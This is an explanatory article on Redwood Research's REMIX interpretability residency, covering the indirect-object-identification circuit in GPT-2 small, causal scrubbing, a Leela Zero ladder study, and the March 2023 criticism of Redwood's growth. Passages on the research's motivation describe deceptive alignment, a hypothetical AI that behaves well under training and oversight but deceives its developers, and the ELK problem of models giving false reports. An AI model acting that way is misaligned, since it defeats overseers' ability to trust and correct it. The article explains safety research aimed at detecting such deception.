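# Redwood Research's REMIX residency and its departure from interpretability

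## Explaining small language models in 2022, and how Redwood came to it

Redwood Research is an AI safety nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In the winter of 2022–2023 it brought a few dozen newcomers there for a month-long residency, the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment, or REMIX. Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations its internal parts perform, much as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. The residents tried to explain small language models this way, mostly GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers and about 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. By the end of March 2023, outside critics were reporting that Redwood was moving away from this kind of research, which its leaders have since said they should not have done.

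The residency was modelled on a study that Redwood published in 2022. Given the words "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small continues with "Mary", and Redwood's researchers set out to explain how. They called the task indirect object identification, or IOI, because Mary is the indirect object of the sentence. This was an odd subject for a safety organisation, and the reasons for studying it go back to Redwood's first year.

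### From fan fiction to the insides of models

Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief technology officer at the time, and Ryan Greenblatt, who joined some months after it began, have recounted much of this history in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*. They say the organisation began in mid-2021, when Shlegeris and some colleagues dropped another project to run experiments on AI safety. By October 2021 Redwood had ten staff. Nate Thomas was chief executive and sat on the board with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, and Holden Karnofsky of the funder Open Philanthropy.

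Redwood's first project was on adversarial training, in which people search for inputs that make a model fail and then train the model on them. In the test case, one model proposed continuations of fan fiction stories, and a second model, a classifier, had to reject every continuation in which somebody got hurt. Human attackers, helped by a software tool, looked for injuries that the classifier missed. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) reported that they could make the classifier very cautious without lowering the quality of the text it let through.

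Redwood had wanted a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injury, but it did not get one. Shlegeris said the new techniques beat the standard ones somewhat, but "not hugely and definitely not perfectly". Redwood's first public account made the project sound more successful than it was. After complaints, the most helpful of them from Karnofsky, the team published an apology and a more cautious version.

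Christiano had proposed the project, which used injuries in fan fiction as a stand-in for worse failures. In *Why I'm excited about Redwood Research's current project*, he tied it to deceptive alignment, the worry that an AI system might look nice during training, while humans are in control, without being safe to trust afterwards. Such a system might fail only on rare inputs that nobody had thought to try. A classifier that never failed would have been some evidence that training can deal with the problem from the outside, by finding the bad inputs first.

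Interpretability approaches the same problem by examining a model's internals. Suppose two models give the same helpful answer to every example in their training data, one because it is deceiving its developers and the other, as Redwood Research put it when it announced REMIX in October 2022, "for the right reasons". Testing them on those examples can't tell them apart, so the difference has to lie in the computations that produce the answers. Redwood hoped that mature interpretability methods would let people see it. The announcement linked this to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), roughly, how to get a model to report what it knows even when a false report would look just as good to its trainers.

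This is a good argument for wanting interpretability but a weaker one for expecting to get it. It also requires a very thorough explanation, because one that covers most of what a model does is of limited use against deception if the deception could be in the unexplained part. Nobody was close to such an explanation in 2022. Redwood conceded in its own announcement that researchers had explained almost no interesting behaviour of any model, even models that were tiny by the standards of the day.

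Redwood nevertheless had reasons to try. In late 2021 it split its research in two, with one group continuing the adversarial training and another starting on interpretability. The AI company Anthropic had shared unpublished work on the insides of small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. Christiano thought the direction was reasonable and had some ideas for it, and Shlegeris thought it suited his strengths in mathematical and conceptual thinking. Shlegeris advised his colleague Kevin Ro Wang, who went on to lead the IOI study, to "find the biggest circuit ever".

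### How a transformer scores the next word

A transformer breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The work Anthropic had shared became *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), whose way of describing this process has become standard.

The model first turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers, its embedding, and adds numbers that encode the token's position. This gives one vector for "When", one for "John", and so on up to the final "to". Each vector then passes through the layers as a running total, which Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream. Every part of every layer reads from this stream and adds its result to it. The stream itself only carries information from earlier parts of the model to later ones.

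Each layer of GPT-2 small holds 12 attention heads and one MLP (multilayer perceptron). The MLP processes each position separately, so it cannot carry anything from "Mary" to the end of the sentence. Attention heads can. A head computes, for each position, a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones, and then adds up transformed copies of whatever it finds there. In symbols, the output of a head at position *i* is

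h(x)ᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · W_O W_V xⱼ

where xⱼ is the residual stream at position *j*, Aᵢⱼ is the weight on that position, and W_O and W_V are matrices fixed by training. Researchers say that the head "attends" to a position when its weight there is large. The weights come from comparing a "query" vector at the reading position with a "key" vector at each position it might read from. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that the two halves of the formula come apart: A settles where a head reads, and W_O W_V settles what it carries away. One can therefore study the two separately, and the IOI study leaned on this heavily.

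After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at the final position by a matrix called the unembedding. This produces the logits, one score per token, which a standard formula converts into probabilities. The difference between two words' logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, and Redwood used this logit difference to measure the behaviour. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated 100,000 sentences of the John-and-Mary kind from 15 templates and found an average logit difference of 3.56 in favour of the right name, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

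How well GPT-2 small does the task depends on the measure. The model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but gave the right name an average probability of 49%, because many other words could follow "gave a drink to". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), one of many later studies to use the task, scored the exact next word and found the model right 79.7% of the time. Redwood's explanation covers only how the model chooses between Mary and John, not why it expects a name there.

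### The circuit

An easy way to get the right answer is to list the names in the sentence (John, Mary, John), remove any that occur twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues argued that GPT-2 small does more or less this, using 26 of its 144 attention heads. They called these heads and the connections between them a circuit, meaning a small part of the model's computational graph that produces one behaviour.

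Two kinds of experiment support a claim like that. One is ablation, which removes a part of the model to see what stops working. The simplest method sets the part's output to zero, but later parts may rely on its usual value, and the team found the results noisy. They replaced the output with an average instead. At first they averaged over IOI sentences, and removing the heads that detect a repeated name seemed to do little harm. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so the average still contained the information that there was a repeat. The team then averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, which removed that information.

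The other kind of experiment is activation patching. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, replaces an internal value with the value from a different prompt, and checks whether the answer changes. To find the circuit, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits using path patching, a version that confines the swap to one route between two parts of the model.

Three heads in the last layers turned out to raise the score of "Mary" most directly. They attend to "Mary" from the end of the sentence and copy what they find. As a check, the researchers computed what these heads would write if they attended entirely to a given name. That name came out among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. The next step back was to ask which heads made these three attend to "Mary" and not to "John", and then which heads supplied those. The finished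 circuit has seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about "John" to the word after its first mention |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and record its position |
| Induction heads | 4 | Record the same thing by another route, through the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry the record to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers off "John" |
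| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Take over the copying if the name movers are missing |

The "S" in S-inhibition stands for the subject, John. The most thorough part of the study examines whether these four heads pass on the name to avoid or its position in the sentence. To separate the two, the researchers used patching to insert the heads' output from a sentence that began "When Mary and John" into the run on "When John and Mary". John is the repeated name in both, but his first mention is in a different position. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now scored "John" higher than "Mary". When they kept the positions and changed the names at random, it fell only to 2.45. The heads therefore mostly pass on the position, along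 with some information about the name itself.

Nobody had expected the model to use pointers, and there was no good explanation for its negative name movers. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads make the model less confident in its predictions, which limits the penalty when it gets a name wrong.

### How good is the explanation?

When the team removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, even though these heads wrote the answer. Other heads that had contributed little before were now copying the name, and the negative name movers had weakened. The team called the eight most important replacements backup name movers, though only four of them closely resemble the originals. The researchers suggested that dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, had made the model robust to missing parts, but they left the cause and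 the mechanism open.

This is a problem for ablation, because if removing a part changes what the other parts do, a small drop in performance does not show that the part was unimportant. Wang and colleagues responded with three tests for a circuit. F(M) is the average logit difference of the whole model, and F(C) is that of the circuit alone, with everything outside it ablated.

Faithfulness requires F(C) to be close to F(M). The gap was 0.46 out of 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. Completeness requires the two scores to stay close when any set of the circuit's heads is removed from both the circuit and the full model. A circuit that omits the backups would fail this test, because only the full model would recover from losing its name movers. Minimality requires every head in the circuit to matter after at least one such removal. All 26 did, though some shifted the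 logit difference by little more than 1%.

The explanation fell short on completeness. There are far too many possible sets K to test them all. Random sets and sets made up of a whole class of heads gave small discrepancies. But when the researchers searched for the worst case, adding heads to K one at a time to widen the gap, they found discrepancies of up to 3.09. That is about 87% of the original 3.56, the same share of performance the circuit was supposed to explain. The sets that produced these large discrepancies mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation.

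The team also built a simpler circuit for comparison, without the backups or the negative heads. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than that of the full 26-head circuit, even though it left out heads that the model demonstrably uses. So an explanation can score high on faithfulness and still miss important parts. Alexandre Variengien, another co-author, later tested the 26-head circuit with causal scrubbing, a stricter test that Redwood had developed in the meantime, and about half of the logit difference remained.

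The explanation also had gaps that the tests did not cover. The researchers never intervened on the MLPs while tracing the circuit. Removing any single MLP after the first layer did little damage, but removing all of them left the model unable to do the task, so they must contribute something that the explanation omits. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, the researchers found a similarly small set of heads writing the answer, but some of these attended to neither name.

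Still, the explanation led to a correct prediction. If the model finds Mary by ruling out the repeated name, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. The researchers added a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", between the trip to the store and John's gift. The share of cases in which the wrong name scored higher rose from 0.7% to 23.4%, and the average logit difference fell to 1.23. Adding a sentence about John instead lowered the error rate to 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that someone could have found these prompts by trial and error. They also noticed that the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" in such sentences, which the circuit does not explain. The result therefore supports the general account of how the model finds the name more strongly than it supports the details of the circuit.

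Wang and colleagues presented the study at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, in 2023, and it became the field's standard example. It is now familiar enough that GPT-5 can describe the circuit on request. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 gets the main classes of heads right but credits the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood.

Redwood's researchers knew that IOI was an easy case. They chose it partly because a simple recipe solves it, and a behaviour with a simple recipe is more likely than most to have a tidy circuit. In the REMIX announcement, Shlegeris called this "streetlight interpretability", after the man who looks for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there. He suspected that models get most of their performance from huge numbers of correlations and rules of thumb, and that tasks like IOI are the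 exception. But he was still learning from each new example, and guessed that he might start to learn less from each one after another ten or so. REMIX was Redwood's attempt to get those examples quickly by having many people work on them at once.

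## How the residency was run, what it cost and where its participants went

Redwood called for applications to REMIX on 27 October 2022. The organisers Nadeau, Davies, Shlegeris and Thomas wrote in *Apply to the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX)* (2022) that they expected to accept 30 to 50 people for at least a month each. They thought a newcomer might plausibly make an important discovery because so few people had worked on mechanistic interpretability.

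Applicants had to know Python, linear algebra and a machine learning library such as PyTorch, but they did not need experience in interpretability. Those who had never studied transformers would get preparatory material that took them through building one. Redwood hoped for people with a background in any empirical science, including economics and biology, because most of the work would be designing experiments and interpreting the results. It also told applicants that they did not have to be planning a career in AI safety or care about effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that most of Redwood's staff and money came from.

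Redwood promised to pay for housing, travel and the residents' time, though it had not yet settled the rate. Applicants filled in a form, took programming tests from the recruiting company Triplebyte and then had an interview. Because Redwood was paying people to do research, it could not guarantee the right visa to applicants from abroad, and it suggested that some exceptional candidates might take part remotely.

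Most residents were to come in December or January. The organisers told readers who asked that applicants would probably have to be free in January, when they expected one large final cohort. Some people would arrive earlier to test the teaching material. Others would stay for about two months as team leaders, first learning the tools and then advising newcomers, so part of the supervision would come from people with only a few weeks' experience of this research.

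One reader, a junior programmer on the American East Coast, objected that no employer would give someone in that position two months off for a project that didn't help the company. Another replied that several software firms would have allowed it. The objection still suggests that students and people between jobs were the most likely to come.

### A week of training, then supervised research

Redwood modelled the first week on MLAB, the machine learning bootcamp it had already run twice, with a prepared curriculum and pair programming. Participants in the second MLAB had given an average of 9.2 out of 10 when Redwood asked how likely they were to recommend it to a friend.

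On Monday the residents would learn Redwood's software library, which treats a model as a graph of computations that the user can rewrite. With it, a researcher could extract or replace the output of one attention head without writing error-prone code for each experiment. On Tuesday they would reproduce known results about induction heads in a small language model. These heads continue repeated patterns. If "Petunia" followed "Aunt" earlier in a text, an induction head raises the score of "Petunia" when "Aunt" comes up again. On Wednesday the residents would use causal scrubbing to test an explanation of these heads. On Thursday they would study a small transformer trained to judge whether the parentheses in a string balance, and on Friday they would reproduce some of the IOI findings.

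After that they would work in small groups, mostly on GPT-2 small, and spend part of their time presenting their findings and criticising one another's. Nobody had to arrive with a research plan, because Redwood's staff would direct the research by default. The organisers also considered setting up a wiki where groups could compare observations, and assigning staff to fix tools that were holding people up.

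In the announcement, a Redwood researcher described the work as a cycle of noticing something odd, forming a vague idea of what a part of the model does, designing a test and finding the idea half right. Designing the test was the hard part, because a careless experiment may rule out a hunch that is correct but incomplete. An experienced researcher might recognise this and keep the idea, but a beginner with three weeks left might well drop it.

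### Why Redwood thought so many people could do this at once

Through the residency's research, Redwood wanted to learn how often its several findings about IOI in GPT-2 small held for other tasks or models, and whether different models produce the same behaviour in similar ways. Studying each new behaviour might also reveal something unexpected, as the work on IOI had with its pointers. More worked examples would show how good the existing techniques were, and might help Redwood automate them.

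Besides the results, Redwood wanted to find people to hire, and it expected residents who went elsewhere to take useful skills with them. The organisers also wanted practice in case somebody one day needed to run a huge collaborative project on alignment.

Until then, Redwood had seen the lack of a clear standard of evidence as a serious obstacle to dividing interpretability research among many people. Beginners could produce many explanations, and someone experienced would have to work out which ones to believe. Redwood thought causal scrubbing had eased this problem, because it automatically derives a large set of experiments from a proposed explanation. The organisers planned to require it for all serious research that residents submitted for internal review. They acknowledged that the test could reject an explanation but not confirm it, and still expected it to make reviewing much faster.

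This was a sensible way to check results, but it helped less with finding them. A group can learn from a failed test that its explanation is wrong or incomplete, but not what to try next or whether the behaviour was worth studying. For those decisions, residents depended on Redwood's staff and whatever outside advice they could get.

### Shlegeris's reservations

Shlegeris raised his streetlight objection in the announcement when answering a question about how useful this research would be for models that might endanger humanity. He already had some evidence from Redwood's first attempt to explain how a model chooses between the words "is" and "was". The choice seemed to depend on a huge number of small effects, and he guessed that this was more typical than IOI.

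Shlegeris wrote that it was unclear even how to state the goal of interpretability when no simple, human-understandable rule describes what a model is doing. He saw REMIX as exploring a part of the problem that he strongly suspected people could solve, rather than addressing the biggest uncertainties. Redwood was also looking for better strategies, and he thought that search might be the best research available. He still considered streetlight interpretability "pretty good".

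He guessed that he might learn less from each example after ten or so more projects. If 30 to 50 residents worked in groups of two to four, they would complete something like eight to 25 projects, so one winter could be enough to reach that point. This need not count against REMIX, since reaching that point quickly is a reasonable goal, but it does make REMIX hard to defend as the first step of a long programme of the same kind.

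Shlegeris estimated that the research would be worth the money, and probably the organisers' time too. But he did not fully trust this estimate, because it is unusual for a large group of people to make research progress just by coming together. Redwood therefore went ahead partly for what he called "more boring" reasons, which were to train people and to learn how to run large projects. Skills in explaining small models would be most useful to Redwood if it kept explaining them, but by the following March the critics understood that it planned to continue this research for at most another six months.

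### What came out of it

There is no complete public record of the residents' projects. The critics believed that Redwood had never written up a significant part of its research, whether by REMIX residents or its own staff. Some reviewers of their criticism had seen unpublished Redwood work and thought it generally weaker than the published work. Counting the work that credits the programme in its text therefore gives only a minimum for what the residents did, and leaves out whatever Redwood learned privately.

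Two research papers meet that standard. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), Hanna, Liu and Variengien studied how GPT-2 small completes a sentence with a later year. They thanked Redwood for running REMIX, which had given them "many of the ideas, techniques, and collaborations" behind the paper, and for later computing and travel support. Variengien, who had already worked on the IOI study, supervised the experiments and the writing.

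The other is *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), the paper on ACDC, an algorithm that searches for circuits automatically. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues wrote that the work "would not have been possible" without REMIX's support. Oliver Hayman, a resident, had built an earlier prototype during the programme. The work directly fulfilled the hope that worked examples would help to automate the research, because the team tested its algorithm on circuits that people had already found by hand, including IOI and the greater-than task.

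Both papers took more than a month. The greater-than study appeared in May 2023, well after the January cohort, and Redwood helped its authors in the meantime. The residency seems to have been long enough for people to find a problem and collaborators, but a publishable explanation took longer.

A third record of the residency is *Mech Interp Project Advising Call*, in which Neel Nanda talks with Tessa Barton and Kushal Jain about their project on memorisation in GPT-2 small. Nanda, an interpretability researcher from outside Redwood, advised several REMIX teams and published a recording of this session.

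### How a Go program reads ladders

A study of the board game Go belongs only partly on the list, because Haoxing Du carried it out as a Redwood intern, not as a resident. But Du credited two residents, Naomi Bashkansky and Oliver Hayman, with contributing to its central part, and thanked them, along with Hans Gundlach and Alok Singh, as members of the "Go Pod". The study also shows what happened when Redwood's methods were used outside language models.

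In *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Du (2023) examined Leela Zero, an open-source program that closely copies DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero. Leela Zero chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Du studied only the network, which has 47 million parameters, well under half as many as GPT-2 small. Given a position, the network scores 362 possible moves, one for each point on the board plus passing, and predicts who will win.

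Du asked how Leela Zero reads ladders. In a ladder, one player chases a group of enemy stones diagonally across the board. Each attacking move forces a reply, and at the edge the attacker captures the whole group. If the defender already has a stone in the path, called a ladder breaker, the group can escape. Human beginners learn this easily, but it has been hard to get Go programs to do it. Many programs use a separate routine to work out ladders, but Leela Zero uses only its network.

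For 50 pairs of boards, one with a breaker and one without, Du measured the score of the move that continues the ladder. On average the network gave it a probability of about 40% when the path was clear and 3.4% when a stone blocked it. Du then used activation patching, copying internal values from the run on the blocked board into the run on the clear one. The size of the effect was

effect = (log p_patched − log p_clear) / (log p_blocked − log p_clear)

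where p is the probability of the ladder move. An effect of 0 means that the copied values made no difference, and 100% means that they accounted for the network's whole change of mind.

The network has 40 layers, each with 256 channels. A channel is a 19-by-19 grid of numbers, one for each point on the board. Du found that patching only channel 118 in the first five layers, a total of 1,805 numbers, produced 79.9% of the full effect. Based on the average figures, this would lower the probability of the ladder move from about 40% to about 6%. The next most important channel produced 15.7% of the full effect.

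Du also concluded that the network probably reads ladders with simple heuristics, not by playing them out internally move by move. Du had found channels that looked as if they played out the ladder, but they turned out to have no causal role in the judgement. The timing also supported this conclusion. Information can spread by at most two points of the board per layer, so in one of Du's examples the breaker needs at least four layers to affect the ladder move. Channel 118 distinguishes the two boards by layer 4, which is almost as early as possible.

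How the network produces the contents of channel 118 is much less clear. Du traced them back to 154 layer-channel combinations, but these recovered only 31.5% of the ladder judgement, about 40% of what channel 118 itself accounted for. The computation spreads widely after layer 4. Du decided not to map it because a full circuit would have to be found in a graph of 10,240 parts, compared with 156 for GPT-2 small at the level of detail used for IOI, and a circuit that large would have explained little to a human reader.

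Channel 118 seems to respond to a stone in the relevant place whether or not there is a ladder for it to break. When Du moved a stone so that the ladder no longer existed, the network's preferred moves changed completely, but the channel stayed almost the same. Some other part of the network must detect the ladder, and Du did not find it.

A ladder can run towards any of the four corners, and the network has to learn each case separately because nothing in its design makes them equivalent. Du had studied only one direction. The residents, Bashkansky and Hayman, looked at the other three and found that each appeared to have a similar breaker channel, again early in the network and with a large effect. This result is modest but useful, since it makes it less likely that Du's finding was peculiar to one direction.

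Du's best evidence that the methods worked involved passing, a different part of the game. Du read the network's weights and found that it stores information about passing along the top edge of its internal board. The weights implied that the network should be more likely to pass in a certain position than in the same position rotated, even though the rules of Go treat the two alike. Du tested this and found that the probability of passing was two to three times higher. Du acknowledged that the boards were fairly artificial, but it is hard to see how anyone would have thought to try them without looking inside the network.

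Du came away more optimistic about interpreting larger models, but the ladder results also support Shlegeris's more pessimistic guess. Du had chosen ladders because a simple rule describes them, which is also why Redwood had chosen IOI. Most of the mechanism remained unexplained, even though the model was smaller than GPT-2 small and the behaviour had been chosen for being tractable.

### Money, mentors and the critics of March 2023

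At the end of March 2023, an anonymous group of critics published a long assessment of Redwood on the Effective Altruism Forum, after first sending Redwood a draft. They said Redwood had scaled up its interpretability projects too quickly, and gave REMIX as an example. They wrote that Redwood had temporarily brought in 30 to 50 junior staff, and that many of the projects had failed in predictable and avoidable ways for lack of research mentorship.

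The range of 30 to 50 matches the number Redwood had said it expected to accept, so it may be the target rather than a count of who came. The critics based their judgement about mentorship on private conversations and did not identify the projects that had failed or say what better advice would have changed.

Numbers alone don't show whether REMIX had enough mentors. The critics counted ten researchers at Redwood when they wrote and 15 at its peak, or 20 with interns. If ten researchers had all mentored residents, each would have had three to five. MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with established researchers, had 58 fellows and 17 mentors that winter, according to *Wes Gurnee*, a profile on its website. That is between three and four fellows per mentor, so REMIX's ratio may not have been much worse.

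MATS also differed from REMIX in its structure and staffing. MATS fellows had six weeks online followed by two months in Berkeley, and a separate team helped them when their research got stuck. Their mentors came from several organisations, including Anthropic and Redwood. REMIX drew mainly on Redwood's own small staff, and the critics' first complaint about Redwood was that it had hardly any senior machine learning researchers. They said its most experienced one had spent four years at OpenAI, about as long as a doctorate takes.

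Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who advised Redwood, disagreed with their view of Shlegeris. He thought Shlegeris was a stronger researcher than most people with a doctorate in machine learning, very good at conceptual work but weaker than them at experiments. This is a better response to the charge of general inexperience than to the complaint about REMIX, because residents most needed help with experiments.

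The critics put Redwood's funding since 2021 at just over $21 million. They estimated that about $14 million was for Redwood's own operations and that the rest paid for Constellation, an office Redwood ran for itself and other AI safety organisations. In a later comment, they estimated that 25–30% of Redwood's spending had gone into scaling up projects before it had a research agenda it was confident in. They gave REMIX as an example but did not explain how they reached the figure.

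That share of the $14 million would be between $3.5 million and $4.2 million, but it covers other projects as well as REMIX, and they did not specify which total their percentage referred to. A participant in Redwood's training programmes gave a more concrete example of waste, saying that some servers had run up bills of more than $10,000 while unused and that Redwood had been in no hurry to shut them down.

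The critics granted that rapid growth had been easier to defend when Redwood was planning it, because funders of AI safety then seemed to have more money than good projects. About two weeks after Redwood announced REMIX, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and with it a charitable fund that had promised Redwood a $6.6 million grant, which Redwood never received. The residency therefore went ahead when funding was much scarcer than it had been during planning.

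Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, replied under the post that the organisation's most important error so far was "trying to scale up too quickly", which had strained inexperienced managers and contributed to some employees having a bad time. He said this happened because Redwood wasn't clear about what kind of research it wanted to produce. Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra, both of Open Philanthropy, had raised concerns about this with him several times. He had worried that waiting for more clarity would slow the organisation's learning and deny people a chance to contribute, but he now thought he had been wrong.

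His reply did not mention REMIX by name, so it is not an admission that the residents lacked supervision. Thomas also disputed parts of the post. He thought causal scrubbing was Redwood's most important output, substantially more important than the IOI study that had impressed the critics. If he was right, judging Redwood's work mainly by its conference papers would miss much of its value. That argument is harder to make for REMIX, whose participants were applying a method they had not invented.

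Steinhardt, defending the earlier project on adversarial training, objected more generally that after an ambitious project fails, people can always tell a convincing story about why it was bound to fail. This partly answers critics who call unnamed projects predictable failures. It is a weaker answer to the charge that Redwood grew too soon, because Karnofsky and Cotra had made that criticism beforehand. Shlegeris had also written, before any residents arrived, that the returns might fall.

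### Where people went

REMIX is easier to defend as training than as a way of producing research. A member of ARC Evals commented on the same post that Redwood's programmes had been the team's largest single source of hires. ARC Evals, which tested AI models for dangerous abilities, was then part of Christiano's Alignment Research Center and is now the independent organisation METR. Three of its employees and two people on work trials had come through Redwood.

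The writer disclosed being close to people at Redwood. The count included MLAB participants and people who had applied to Redwood or worked there, as well as REMIX residents, so the comment does not show how many of the five came from the residency. Still, five people mattered to a team that was just starting out. They went on to do different work from what REMIX had taught, which is some evidence for Redwood's prediction that the skills would be useful outside interpretability, or at least that its programmes attracted people whom other safety organisations wanted.

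Residents' own accounts are scarce. One wrote on finishing the month that "sometimes, life can just be an order of magnitude better", which suggests a happy stay in Berkeley but gives no information about the research.

Later careers are best documented for people connected with the programme. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists the January 2025 affiliations of three people who co-wrote the ACDC paper, all at organisations that do interpretability research: Arthur Conmy at Google DeepMind, Stefan Heimersheim at Apollo Research and Adrià Garriga-Alonso at FAR AI. REMIX supported the ACDC paper, but the residency can't be credited with launching all three careers, because Conmy had already co-written the IOI study.

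Others moved towards testing or monitoring the behaviour of AI systems. Chris MacLeod, who worked on the curricula of MLAB and REMIX, has also worked with METR on testing models' capabilities, according to his FAR.AI profile. Du went on to the Susan Calvin Project, which tries to detect misbehaviour by AI systems in real use and argues that AI companies should not be the only ones monitoring for it.

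## Causal scrubbing: putting a number on an explanation

Redwood published *Causal Scrubbing* on 3 December 2022, as the first REMIX residents were due to arrive. Eight people, including Shlegeris, Greenblatt and Thomas, wrote it. They thought researchers were judging explanations of neural networks by ad hoc methods, and they wanted something closer to automatic software testing. Anyone checking a result had to understand it in depth and then rely on their own judgement, which would not work for large teams or large models.

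Any explanation of a model implies that some differences between inputs don't affect some of its parts. If an attention head only detects that a name occurs twice, the particular name should not matter. Replacing the head's output with its output on another sentence that repeats a name should then leave the model's performance unchanged. Causal scrubbing simultaneously makes every such replacement that the explanation allows and measures how much of the model's performance remains.

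### An explanation as a pair of graphs

A toy model, adapted from an example in Redwood's post, receives three whole numbers from 1 to 6 and has to answer "yes" if the first or the second is above 3. Part A of the model checks the first number, part B checks the second, part C does something with the third, and part D combines their outputs into an answer. A researcher who doesn't know how the model works has to propose a hypothesis, which consists of two graphs and a mapping between them.

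The model's graph, G, has a node for each computation and an arrow wherever one computation feeds another. G includes the step that compares the model's answer with the correct label, so its final output is the loss, a measure of error. The researcher may rewrite G, for instance by splitting a sum into its terms, as long as the new version gives the same output on every input.

The interpretation, I, is a simpler graph that a person can understand. Here it has one node for "is the first number above 3?", another for "is the second number above 3?", and a third that combines them with "or". The mapping, c, assigns each node of I to its own node of G. Wherever I has an arrow between two nodes, G must have an arrow between the corresponding nodes.

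Together these determine which inputs should be interchangeable for each part. If A stands for "is the first number above 3?", (5, 1, 2) and (6, 4, 4) are interchangeable for A. The researcher doesn't have to specify how A represents the answer. Any node of G without a counterpart in I, such as C, counts as unimportant, so its value on one input should work as well as its value on any other.

### Working backwards from the answer

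The algorithm first picks a random reference input, say (2, 5, 1), for which the right answer is "yes". This input provides the label and determines which replacements are acceptable, but the algorithm never runs the whole model on it.

It then starts at the output and works backwards. For D, it picks a random input on which the interpretation also gives "yes", say (6, 1, 3). Computing D requires values from A, B and C. The first number in (6, 1, 3) is high, so for A it picks another input with a high first number, say (4, 2, 5). The second number is low, so for B it picks one with a low second number, say (1, 3, 6). C is unimportant, so any input will do, say (3, 6, 2). The model therefore runs with a first number of 4, a second of 3 and a third of 2, and outputs "yes", which matches the label.

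In a deeper model, the algorithm repeats this at every level until it reaches the inputs. If one part feeds several others, the algorithm treats each route as a separate copy and may pick a different input for each. Redwood proved that this gives the most random mixture of inputs possible, as long as each node still receives the combinations of values it normally would under the interpretation. The computation can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation.

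After many reference inputs, the algorithm averages the loss. Redwood turned this into a percentage:

loss recovered = (L_baseline − L_scrubbed) / (L_baseline − L_model)

Here L_model is the loss of the unaltered model and L_scrubbed is the loss after all the replacements. For L_baseline, Redwood usually shuffled the labels, so that the model's answers were unrelated to the questions. A score of 100% means the replacements did not raise the loss on average, and 0% means the explanation did no better than assuming no connection between inputs and outputs. The score can be negative or exceed 100%, so it is not a true fraction despite its name.

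In the toy example, we can assign a loss of 1 to a wrong answer and 0 to a right one. The model makes no mistakes, so L_model is 0. If all inputs are equally likely, three quarters of the labels are "yes", and a shuffled label disagrees with the model's answer with probability 2 × ¾ × ¼ = 0.375. Under the correct hypothesis, no replacement changes the answer, so L_scrubbed is 0 and the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss.

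Now suppose the researcher wrongly thinks only the first number matters. For the reference input (2, 5, 1), the algorithm still has to give A a low first number, say from (1, 3, 6). But because B supposedly doesn't matter, the algorithm can take B's value from any input, say (4, 2, 5). The model then receives a first number of 1 and a second of 2 and outputs "no", which is wrong.

When the first number is high, this scrubbed model is always right. When it is low, which happens half the time, the label and the model's answer depend on two unrelated second numbers, so they disagree half the time. L_scrubbed is therefore 0.25, and the loss recovered is (0.375 − 0.25) / 0.375, or 33%.

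Always answering "yes" would also give a loss of 0.25. With this guess as the baseline, the same hypothesis would recover none of the loss, even though it has found half of the mechanism.

Earlier studies had replaced values inside a model with zero or an average, but Redwood took the replacements from other inputs. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* explains why with an imaginary model that normally uses parts M1 and M2 but has learned to use M3 if M2 outputs zero. Setting M2 to zero triggers the backup, so M2 looks unimportant. Giving M2 a normal value from the wrong input feeds the model false information and shows how much it relies on M2. The team also worried that zeros and averages could put a model in states it never enters in ordinary use, with unpredictable results.

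### A model that balances parentheses

Redwood first tried the method on a small transformer that its researchers had already studied by hand. The model has three layers with two attention heads each, and it classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. One simple way to check a string is to read it from right to left, adding one for each closing parenthesis and subtracting one for each opening one. The string is balanced if the count ends at zero and never drops below zero.

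The researchers believed that two heads checked whether the numbers of opening and closing parentheses were equal, and that a third checked whether the running count ever went below zero. They tested this account and then made it more accurate or more detailed. The unaltered model had a loss of 0.0003, and shuffling the labels raised it to 4.30.

| Hypothesis | Loss after scrubbing | Loss recovered |
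|---|---|---|
| Two heads check for equal numbers, and a third checks the running count | 0.52 | 88% |
| The two heads also check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis | 0.30 | 93% |
| As above, with an account of where these two heads get their information | 0.55 | 88% |
| As above, with an account of how an earlier head encodes the share of opening parentheses | 0.53 | 88% |
| The 93% version, with the third head checking every position separately | 0.97 | 77% |
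| As above, with a corrected account of what that head receives at each position | 0.68 | 84% |
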